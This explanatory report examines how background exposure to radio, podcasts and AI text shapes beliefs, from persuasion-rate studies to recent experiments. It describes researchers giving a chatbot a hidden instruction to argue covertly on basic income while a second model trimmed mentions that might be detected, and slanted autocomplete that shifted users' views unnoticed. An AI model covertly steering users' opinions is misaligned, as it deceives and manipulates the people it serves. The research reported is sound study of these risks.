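| Spoken once at the start | Misses it | Can hear it |
| Spoken at intervals | Can hear it | Can hear it |
| Written in the description or shown as a tag | Sees it only if she checks | Misses it |
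| Hidden in the file for software to detect | Depends on her app | Misses it unless the app reads it out |

A single announcement at the start of a radio programme would miss many listeners, since people routinely tune in partway through. Podcast listeners often hear the beginning, because apps usually start an episode there and may play the next one automatically. But someone who starts an episode in the morning and resumes it on the way home heard the announcement hours earlier, and may not have noticed it.

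Repeating the disclosure would help both groups. Suppose a busy listener has a 30% chance of noticing each announcement, independent of the others. With four announcements, she has about a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of noticing at least one. Placing an announcement right after an important claim would also make it easier to connect the two. None of the podcast rules described here clearly requires repetition or this placement.

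The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem. Its transparency duties start in 2026, with a code of practice on marking and labelling, according to *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026); the Act as adopted set the date at 2 August. Companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. People who publish deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial. Publishers of AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest must do the same, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

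The Act requires that people receive this information clearly, and no later than their first exposure to the material. Someone who tunes in halfway through a programme is first exposed to it then, so on a strict reading, one announcement at the start would not be enough for them. Regulators may accept less.

It is also unclear how many AI podcasts must be disclosed as deepfakes. The Act defines a deepfake as material that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A clone of a real presenter's voice clearly fits this definition, but a host with an invented name and biography may not, because she resembles no particular person.

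The duty to give output a machine-readable mark applies whether or not the host resembles a real person. Listeners cannot hear the mark, but a podcast app could detect it and announce "AI-generated voice" whenever someone presses play, including halfway through an episode. The announcement would reach a person who never looks at her phone, but she would still have to remember it at the pharmacy, and it would not tell her whether the claim about sunscreen was true.

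## What radio and podcasts have done to opinions outside the laboratory

Participants in a laboratory know they are being studied, but researchers can test radio's effects in everyday life. If speech that people half-hear changes their opinions, people who can receive a station should come to think differently from similar people who can't. Economists have made this comparison in several countries, usually using votes to measure opinion because elections leave a record for every village or county.

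### Using hills to separate cause from choice

Comparing a station's listeners with everyone else would be misleading, because people choose stations that suit them and owners build transmitters where they expect to find an audience. Researchers can instead compare two towns that are equally far from a transmitter when a ridge blocks the signal to only one of them. If the ridge has no other connection with politics, a later difference between the towns' votes probably comes from the broadcasts.

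McRae (2025), in *From the Pulpit to the Polls*, used this method to study Salem, an American network of Christian and conservative talk stations. An engineering program called the Irregular Terrain Model takes each transmitter's power and antenna height, along with a map of elevations, and predicts how strong the signal will be in every county. McRae then ran the program again as if the ground were flat, and put both results into one equation:

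Republican vote share = β × actual signal + γ × signal over flat ground + other characteristics of the county and year

The signal a county would receive over flat ground depends on how close it is to powerful transmitters, which reflects Salem's choices. With that signal held constant, β measures the effect of differences in reception caused by terrain.

Between 1992 and 1996, Salem grew from 18 stations to 34 and began adding political talk to its religious programmes. An increase of one standard deviation in signal strength raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by about 0.8 percentage points. The effect appeared mainly in counties with many evangelical Protestants and lasted for at least five elections.

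McRae also checked whether the counties that later gained a signal had already been moving towards the Republicans. For 1980 to 1984, long before the expansion, the same calculation gave 0.65 points. That figure could be due to chance, but it is close enough to 0.8 that the method may not have removed every other difference between the counties.

### The persuasion rate

A change of 0.8 points could mean that a station converted a few of its many listeners or most of a small audience. To tell these apart, researchers use the persuasion rate, which is the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whom it converts. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, give the formula:

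f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of people who do what the message urges in places with and without it, eT and eC are the shares exposed to it, and y0 is the share who would do it anyway.

In an invented example, a station tells people to stop using sunscreen. In towns that receive it, half the residents listen and 13% use no sunscreen. In towns that don't, nobody listens and 10% use none. The persuasion rate is:

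100 × (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.5 − 0) × 1 / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 6.7%

Counting people gives the same answer. Of 1,000 residents in a town with the station, 500 listen, and 450 of those would otherwise have used sunscreen. The station made 30 of those 450 stop, or 6.7%.

The persuasion rate can be large even when a message changes the overall outcome only slightly. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of people received it and 80% would have voted anyway, it persuaded half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted. The rate therefore depends heavily on the researcher's estimate of how many people the message reached. In *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political blame and donations, the persuasion rate is 0.94% if the message reached everyone it might have, but about 9.45% if it reached a tenth of them.

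Estimates for a single station can also differ widely. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) lists estimates of 11.6% and 58% for Fox News around the 2000 presidential election. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) shows that the usual formula often overstates the share of people whom a message converts. Persuasion rates can distinguish a weak effect from a very strong one, but they can't reliably rank stations that score 3% and 5%.

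### Serbian radio in Croatia

The case closest to background exposure comes from eastern Croatia, where villagers could pick up Serbian public radio. Croatia and Serbia had fought a war from 1991 to 1995, and a decade later the station still promoted Serbian nationalism. Its broadcasts were meant for listeners in Serbia, but the signal crossed the border and Croats could understand the language. In *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012) studied how the broadcasts affected the Croats who heard them.

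According to the 2014 published version, these listeners tuned in mostly for nonpolitical content. Croatian media experts told the researchers that part of the appeal was hearing singers people remembered from the old Yugoslavia, and that listeners came across political content as well. Most people in the region leave the radio on all day, so much of this listening was probably in the background.

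Researchers stood in the centre of 139 Croatian villages with a portable radio and could hear a Serbian public station in 16 of them. In the 2007 parliamentary election, extreme nationalist Croatian parties won 2.3 percentage points more of the vote in those 16 villages than the roughly 5.7% the researchers would have expected without the station. Reception of Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, made no difference to the vote, so good reception in general doesn't seem to explain the result.

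To find out who was listening, the researchers interviewed 70 people on the streets of nine villages. In villages with reception, 74% listened at least occasionally. So did 38% in villages where the portable radio had picked up nothing, perhaps because some residents had better equipment. After adjustment, the difference in listening was 31.3 points. Only 56.2% of people had voted, so the researchers multiplied the difference in votes by that share:

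(0.0226 × 0.562) / (0.313 × 0.943) ≈ 4.3%

The 0.943 is the share who would not have voted for the extreme nationalists anyway. A similar calculation from predicted signal strength gave 2.7%.

The street survey is the weakest part of this estimate. It included so few people that the unadjusted difference of 36 points could plausibly be anything from about 14 to 58, which would put the persuasion rate between 2% and 10%. The rate also depends on what counts as listening. If listeners are only those who tuned in at least once a week, the difference is 16 points (32% against 16%) and the persuasion rate is about 8%.

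The station made some Croats more hostile to Serbs instead of winning them over to its view, so "persuasion" is also an odd word for its effect. Villages with reception were 35 to 40 percentage points more likely to have anti-Serb graffiti in the centre, with slogans such as "Kill a Serb". The illusory truth effect would have made the station's claims seem more credible to Croats, so it can't be the main explanation.

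DellaVigna and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 80 Croatian students listened to 15 minutes of news and songs. Some heard only Croatian radio. For the others, the last news item and both songs came either from Serbian public radio or from a more neutral Serbian station. Students who had heard Serbian public radio felt the least warmly towards Serbs. None of the news was about the war in Croatia, but one of the songs was about a Serbian paramilitary commander accused of war crimes there.

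Each group sat in its own classroom, so anything else that happened in one room could have affected the whole group. If the result holds, a song can change attitudes within minutes when it reminds people of a war they or their parents lived through. A remark about nanoparticles brings back no comparable memories for most listeners.

### From signal to attention

Even a good survey of listening doesn't measure attention. A man who follows every word of the news and a man who has it on while he mends a fence both count as listeners. Let a be the share of listeners who pay attention, fA the persuasion rate among them, and fB the rate among background listeners. The overall rate is then:

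f = a × fA + (1 − a) × fB

The 4.3% estimate for Croatia is consistent with many combinations of effects on attentive and background listeners. If half the listeners paid attention, the station may have affected 4.3% of each group, or 8.6% of the attentive listeners and none of the others. But if four in five listeners had the radio on in the background, and the broadcasts didn't push attentive listeners the other way, the rate among background listeners was at most 4.3% / 0.8, or about 5.4%.

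Researchers know even less when they have only a map of the signal. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used differences in reception caused by Rwanda's hills to study RTLM, a popular station that encouraged violence against the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. It attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence, to the broadcasts. Reception in neighbouring villages accounted for more of the militia violence than reception in the village itself, which suggests that people who heard the station drew in others who hadn't.

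Danning (2018) objects in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that nobody had checked whether people in villages with better reception listened more. Research in Zambia and Kenya found that men took radios to work in the fields, and that people came to listen while they worked or spent time with others. Many Rwandans farmed on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to RTLM, then climbed down and told people what he had heard.

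Danning also tested whether radio reception helped predict where the violence was worst. Given two areas, a statistical model picked the more violent one 64.4% of the time with reception included and 64.5% without it.

This test is less damaging than it looks. Something that caused a tenth of the violence might barely improve a prediction that already uses many other facts about each area. And if people in places with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, the comparison would normally understate RTLM's effect. Danning's criticism is stronger if the errors follow a pattern, for example if the terrain that blocked the signal also affected where people lived. Where people carry radios around as they work, a map of the signal is a poor guide to who listened, and it doesn't show how closely they listened.

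RTLM is also poor evidence of how radio affects belief, because the station sometimes told listeners where to find particular victims, and a person can act on such instructions without changing his mind.

### Changing norms without changing beliefs

The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck measured beliefs and behaviour separately in a field experiment in Rwanda, published in 2009. For a year, some communities listened to a radio drama about two villages in conflict, with messages against prejudice and violence, while others listened to a drama about health. Paluck assigned the programmes at random, so the results don't depend on terrain or listeners' tastes.

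The drama about conflict changed what listeners thought was normal in their community and some of their behaviour, such as their willingness to disagree openly, but it did little to change their own beliefs. This resembles the finding by Weaver and colleagues that a repeated opinion seems more popular, though Paluck's participants had better grounds for their impressions because they listened in groups and could see how their neighbours reacted. A woman who hears about sunscreen on a podcast alone in her kitchen doesn't learn what her neighbours think, though she may treat the hosts' views as representative of public opinion.

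### Trusted hosts and receptive listeners

The largest effect of a single broadcaster comes from Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest whose programme drew 30 million listeners a week in the United States in the 1930s, according to Wang. Coughlin strongly supported President Franklin Roosevelt in 1933, when about two-thirds of his references to the president were favourable and none were hostile. By the 1936 election he had turned against Roosevelt, and almost 80% of his references to him were hostile.

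Wang found that a signal stronger by one standard deviation cut Roosevelt's share of the vote by 2.4 percentage points and raised the share of people who listened regularly by 12.1 points. Wang estimates that Roosevelt would have won 70.7% of the vote in these counties without the broadcasts, so those voters were the ones Coughlin could still turn:

0.024 / (0.121 × 0.707) ≈ 28%

In counties with many Catholics, the rate was about 38%. The 28% estimate has a wide interval, from about 11% to 46%. It also relies on an April 1938 poll that asked people whether they had listened regularly before the election a year and a half earlier. If Coughlin also swayed occasional listeners, the rate among everyone who heard him was lower. Still, the estimate suggests how much influence a host can have over longtime followers, even when he reverses his position.

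In Germany, radio had opposite effects depending on who controlled it and who was listening. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) found in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* that Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with radio while the democratic government was broadcasting its own political news. The effect reversed in early 1933, once the Nazis controlled the broadcasts. They also found that later anti-Semitic propaganda worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and had the opposite of its intended effect in places with little such history.

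| Broadcasts | Vote studied | Persuasion rate | How researchers measured listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian public radio in Croatia | For extreme nationalists, 2007 | 2.7% to 4.3% | Street survey of 70 people |
| Salem's talk stations | Republican, 1992 to 1996 | About 3% | No direct measure by county |
| Nazi radio | For the Nazi Party, March 1933 | 8.9% | Local radio subscriptions |
| Father Coughlin | Against Roosevelt, 1936 | 28.1% | Poll taken in 1938 |
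| Pro-government German radio | Against extremist parties, 1930 | 36.8% | Local radio subscriptions |

One of the lowest rates comes from the only case where many people had a foreign station on mainly for the music. But the studies differ in country, decade, message and method, so the table can't show that lower attention was the reason.

### From radio to AI-generated podcasts

None of these studies is about podcasts, and their method would not work for podcasts because it relies on hills blocking radio signals. Researchers could instead offer a podcast subscription to a random half of a group of volunteers and compare the two halves' opinions some months later. They would know more about exposure than the radio researchers did, because an app can record which episodes a person played and for how long, though not whether the person was listening.

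A persuasion rate of 3% or 4% and the laboratory effect of 0.37 standard deviations for a repeated statement measure different things. Most people whose opinions shift slightly still vote the same way. Suppose that people's leanings follow a bell curve and that only the 10% with the strongest leanings act on them. If a broadcast moves every listener up by 0.2 standard deviations, the share who act rises from 10% to about 14%, which is a persuasion rate of 4.4%. A shift of 0.37 would give about 9%. A rate like Croatia's could therefore come from a modest shift in the whole audience as easily as from converting a few people completely.

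Voters also have party loyalties and have heard the arguments before, so the radio studies may understate how easily listeners would accept a false claim about a less familiar subject, such as nanoparticles.

In most other respects, the radio studies probably overstate what a typical AI podcast can do. The effects they measured built up over months or years of broadcasts. Neighbours heard the same programmes and could talk about them, and the strongest messages drew on fear, anger or religious loyalty. Episodes from the Inception Point AI network average 69 downloads. At a persuasion rate of 3%, an episode would persuade about two people, even if every download meant one listener and none of them already believed the claim.

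A synthetic presenter that took over a radio station's audience would be closer to the cases in these studies, since many people would hear it the way Croatian villagers heard the news from Belgrade. An AI assistant that people use every day also has an existing audience, and its maker can randomly choose who gets a message instead of relying on terrain to determine who receives it.

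## What happens when an AI system adds persuasion to ordinary use

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment on stealth persuasion, which means arguing for a position within ordinary use of a product without telling the user. For example, someone might ask a chatbot what to pack for a beach holiday and get a useful list that includes a sentence about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. This would be passive exposure but not background exposure, because the user is paying attention to the answer.

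### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

The researchers built a chatbot platform, which ran on the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. For about four weeks, all participants used the platform for paid tasks, such as planning a trip, so that they would get to know and trust it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks and paid them for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

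In the stealth group of 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. When a conversation touched on subjects like jobs, taxes or automation, the chatbot could add one or two sentences about the policy, at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the same chatbot without this instruction. At the end, one of these groups (632 people) had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

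| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for payments of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Median words in sentences naming the policy, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The interval for stealth persuasion touches zero, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about twice the estimate. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no detectable effect and no sign that one was building. The researchers chose the policy partly because few Americans hold firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. They also say that even a change of this size could matter in a close election.

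### Few chances to raise the topic

After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested questions about money and the economy to the home page for all three groups. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to 60% of the stealth group. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

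People in the stealth group each had about 65 conversations, of which only about two mentioned basic income. Many other political topics would have given the chatbot even fewer chances. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. A company spreading the sunscreen claim this way would have to wait until a user asked about skin, holidays or small children.

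Part of the shortage arose because the chatbot rarely mentioned basic income, even when a conversation offered an opening. Velez and colleagues used a classifier to find these openings. It found about 18 per person, but the chatbot used only 11% of them. A second model also deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention seemed forced. A company less concerned about detection could use more of the openings.

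But users noticed even the restrained version. Compared with people who had the ordinary chatbot, the stealth group rated the platform as more biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and more intent on persuading them (by 0.13). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages during the eight weeks.

### The effect on people who met the topic

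The 0.034 is an average over everyone in the stealth group, including the 40% to whom the chatbot never mentioned the policy. Dividing by the share it reached gives a rough effect per person reached:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

Calculating the persuasion rate involves the same step and assumes that the hidden instruction affected only people who saw the policy mentioned, and that none of them would have seen it mentioned without the instruction. The first assumption would fail if the instruction also biased answers about welfare or taxes that never named basic income. Some of the effect would then have occurred among the 40% who didn't see the policy mentioned, and 0.057 would be too high.

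For their own preplanned estimate, the researchers counted people as reached only if the chatbot argued its assigned side instead of just mentioning the policy. The instruction raised the share of people reached by 51 percentage points among those who answered the final survey. The resulting effect is 0.068, with an interval from zero to 0.136.

One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion. A factor of about two comes from the stealth persuasion's limited reach. The remaining factor of about five comes from its weaker effect on the people it did reach, so more chances to raise the argument would not have closed the gap on their own.

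Timing may explain some of that weakness. The open conversation ended just before people answered the questions, whereas a stealth mention could have come weeks earlier. The estimated effect per person reached was 0.14 among people who had a suitable opening within a day of the final survey, and 0.087 among those who had one within seven days. These groups were not random, since they depended on how people used the platform, but the pattern is what one would expect if the effect of a brief mention fades within days.

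Additional mentions did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening. The third of the group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further. Both numbers are very small, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a host could achieve by repeating a claim in twenty episodes.

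A side experiment shows that a hidden instruction can work well when people do discuss the topic. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. It argued to some that social media is good for mental health and gave others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not registered this test in advance.

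One effect seemed to last longer than most. Eight weeks after the first survey, people who had received the one-sided version were still about 0.1 standard deviations less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. The researchers tracked five statements over seven surveys, so this effect could be due to chance. If it is real, a listener might forget the details of an episode about sunscreen but keep a mistaken impression of what dermatologists think.

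### How much an open argument can do

The large effect of the open conversation is typical of experiments in which people agree to discuss politics with a chatbot. In the biggest of these, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

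Some participants read a 200-word message written by an AI model instead of talking to it, which is closer to listening to a podcast. When GPT-4o wrote the message, it moved opinions by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 9.0 for conversation with the same model. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. For both models, the message had about two-thirds of the effect of conversation.

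*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for conversation over a single generic message. Its two experiments, with about 1,800 people each, could reliably detect differences of two points or more, but all the effects were small, at roughly 2.5 to 4 points. If conversation had the 41% advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o, it would have added about 1 to 1.6 points. The experiments could easily have missed a difference that small, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

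Chatbots have also been more persuasive than campaign advertising. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbot conversations to a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The chatbots raised support for the policy by 20 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. A typical chatbot wrote 614 words, which would take about four minutes to read aloud, so some of its advantage may come from saying more rather than from being able to reply.

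Messages seem to be more persuasive when they contain more information. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Instructions to use facts and evidence made the models more persuasive on average, but also less accurate. The share of accurate claims by one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. Telling a model to make things up did not increase its effect, so the false claims do not explain the added persuasion. Chen and colleagues gave their chatbots the same instructions to use information and found no overall benefit, so the result may depend on the model.

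A podcast script can also contain many claims, accurate or not, but participants in these studies were reading and often replying, not half-listening.

### What a podcast can do that a chatbot can't

A podcast host can make a claim about sunscreen without waiting for the subject to come up. It can appear in an episode about holidays, parenting or football and again in the next, and the producer can also devote a whole episode to it. But a chatbot that kept bringing up sunscreen during conversations about tax would look broken or suspicious.

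The chatbot has an advantage over a podcast host because it can respond to a user's actual objections, while the host has to guess what listeners will object to. If a user says that her doctor recommends sunscreen, the chatbot can address that point, and if she asks which brands are safe, it can turn a vague worry into a purchase. But this exchange can also weaken a false claim, because the user can ask for evidence and check it.

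A chatbot can also choose which side to argue with each user. Velez and colleagues built one that argued for basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it. But everyone who plays a podcast hears the same argument, and people who dislike it can stop listening, so the audience may end up being mostly people who already agree.

The results above allow a very rough comparison. If an episode arguing about basic income kept two-thirds of the effect of an open conversation, it would move an attentive listener by about 0.24 standard deviations. A passing remark in an episode about something else would be more like a stealth mention, and would move her by about 0.07. Both figures come from people reading text. Divided attention would probably lower them, unless the listener would have argued with what she heard if she had been paying full attention.

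The difference between the two media may also shrink. The platform in the stealth experiment had a hands-free voice mode and a daily news digest. An assistant that read such a digest aloud while its user cooked could bring up topics on its own, as a podcast host does, and still answer her questions.

### Suggestions that steer writers

AI can also affect people's opinions through the tools they use to express them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, a language model from before ChatGPT, which suggested a continuation when they paused. The suggestions favoured social media for half of these people and criticised it for the other half.

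Afterwards, 45% of those who received favourable suggestions said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without help. The effect size was 0.22 for favourable suggestions and 0.19 for critical ones. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant said that its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30% of those who disagreed with it.

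Participants who wrote quickly followed the assistant more closely, and some may have accepted suggestions to finish sooner. But people who spent four to six minutes on their posts also wrote more in line with its slant, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues on 2,582 people. In the first, suggestions in favour of standardised testing moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. In the second, the researchers had measured opinions weeks earlier and found that they moved towards the assistant's side on issues such as the death penalty. Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference, and one of the researchers told Scientific American that "nothing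 helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggested words. This shift may not be due to seeing the text alone, because they were writing about the topic while the suggestions appeared. Opinions shifted less in another group, which read the same arguments as a list before writing. People who read AI-written text in passing are more like the group that read the list, except that they don't then write an essay about it.

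One explanation is that the assistant determines which ideas a writer considers. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but they could choose only among the ideas the slanted assistant offered. A podcast host also chooses which ideas to mention, but someone listening while washing dishes can carry on without deciding what to do with each one.

Writing assistants may matter more for what other people read. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political questions, and AI models turned those views into paragraphs. The researchers asked participants to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but participants changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. When people post such text, others who scroll past it see a model's wording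 under the name of someone they may know and trust.

### Summaries above the search results

AI-written summaries at the top of search results are a more common example of text that people see while looking for something else. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment on four public debates. People who saw a summary had attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its position than people who saw none. Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes more than those in the middle, but placement did not affect intentions or policy support.

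People may not realise how much such summaries affect them. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) saw AI summaries alongside user reviews, and most said they preferred the reviews. Yet the summary was more influential than the reviews about twice as often as participants said it was. Many were already sceptical of AI, so a label encouraging scepticism might have changed little.

These experiments are closer to everyday passive exposure than a debate with a chatbot. But someone who searches for "is sunscreen safe" wants an answer, so she is likely to read the summary. The results don't show what happens when she glances at the same summary while looking for a shop's opening hours.

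### Chatbot words in human speech

The clearest sign that people absorb something from AI without noticing is a change in their vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve", far more often than people do. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* that words typical of language models had become more common in machine-learning conference talks as well as in paper abstracts. But speakers often prepare such talks in writing, so a chatbot may have supplied the words directly.

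In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by looking for unscripted speech. They trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous conversation from its sound, including hesitations and corrections, and kept 824,634 podcast episodes. They estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining the usage of other words that had followed the same trend before its release in November 2022. They measured ChatGPT's effect as the gap between this estimate and actual use.

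In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" rose to about 44% above the forecast between 13 and 18 months after the release. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, while the share fell slightly in sports podcasts. Use of the word later dropped below the forecast, by 15% in science and technology, as people came to associate it with AI and newer models used it less. Other words that ChatGPT often used, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common.

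These figures can't show how the words spread. Podcast hosts may have picked them up from conversations with ChatGPT, AI-written articles or other people who had started using them. Some AI-generated dialogue may also have passed as spontaneous speech in the later years, although "delve" was declining by then.

An experiment with 496 people tested one of these routes. Participants played a picture-guessing game by text with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

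This is good evidence that people can pick up the wording of AI text while focused on something else, in this case winning a game. But they had to understand the words to play, so they were paying attention to them. Saying "mug" also doesn't commit anyone to a claim about the world, and people have no reason to resist it. A listener could pick up a host's favourite phrases without coming to believe anything the host said about sunscreen.

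### Tests of AI media in the background

No experiment found so far measured what people believed after background exposure to synthetic speech or AI-written text. The closest ones involve either AI-generated podcasts that people listen to deliberately or human speech played to distracted listeners.

*From SERPs to Sound* (2026) uses the material most similar to background media. In the experiment, 483 people viewed a page of search results and listened to an AI-generated podcast on a controversial topic. It tested whether the order mattered, and whether this depended on the viewpoint presented. The paper describes podcasts as a more passive way to take in information than searching, and cites preliminary work that found no significant difference in how much the two changed attitudes. That comparison is about the choice of medium, not how much attention a listener has left for it.

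Some evidence suggests that people would listen to AI-generated news while busy. For *GenPod* (2024), a study of AI-generated news podcasts and emotions, researchers first spoke to a small group of people, who described listening to podcasts while commuting, doing chores and writing code. Some expected AI to be less biased than a human presenter, which could make them less inclined to question a synthetic host.

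*Everything We Hear* (2024) proposes an experiment that would address part of this question. ChatGPT would write podcast scripts, and researchers would add misinformation by hand and convert the scripts to synthetic speech. Listeners would hear warning sounds and later try to identify the false passage. The proposal lists the demands of the listener's task as one variable to consider, but it reports no results.
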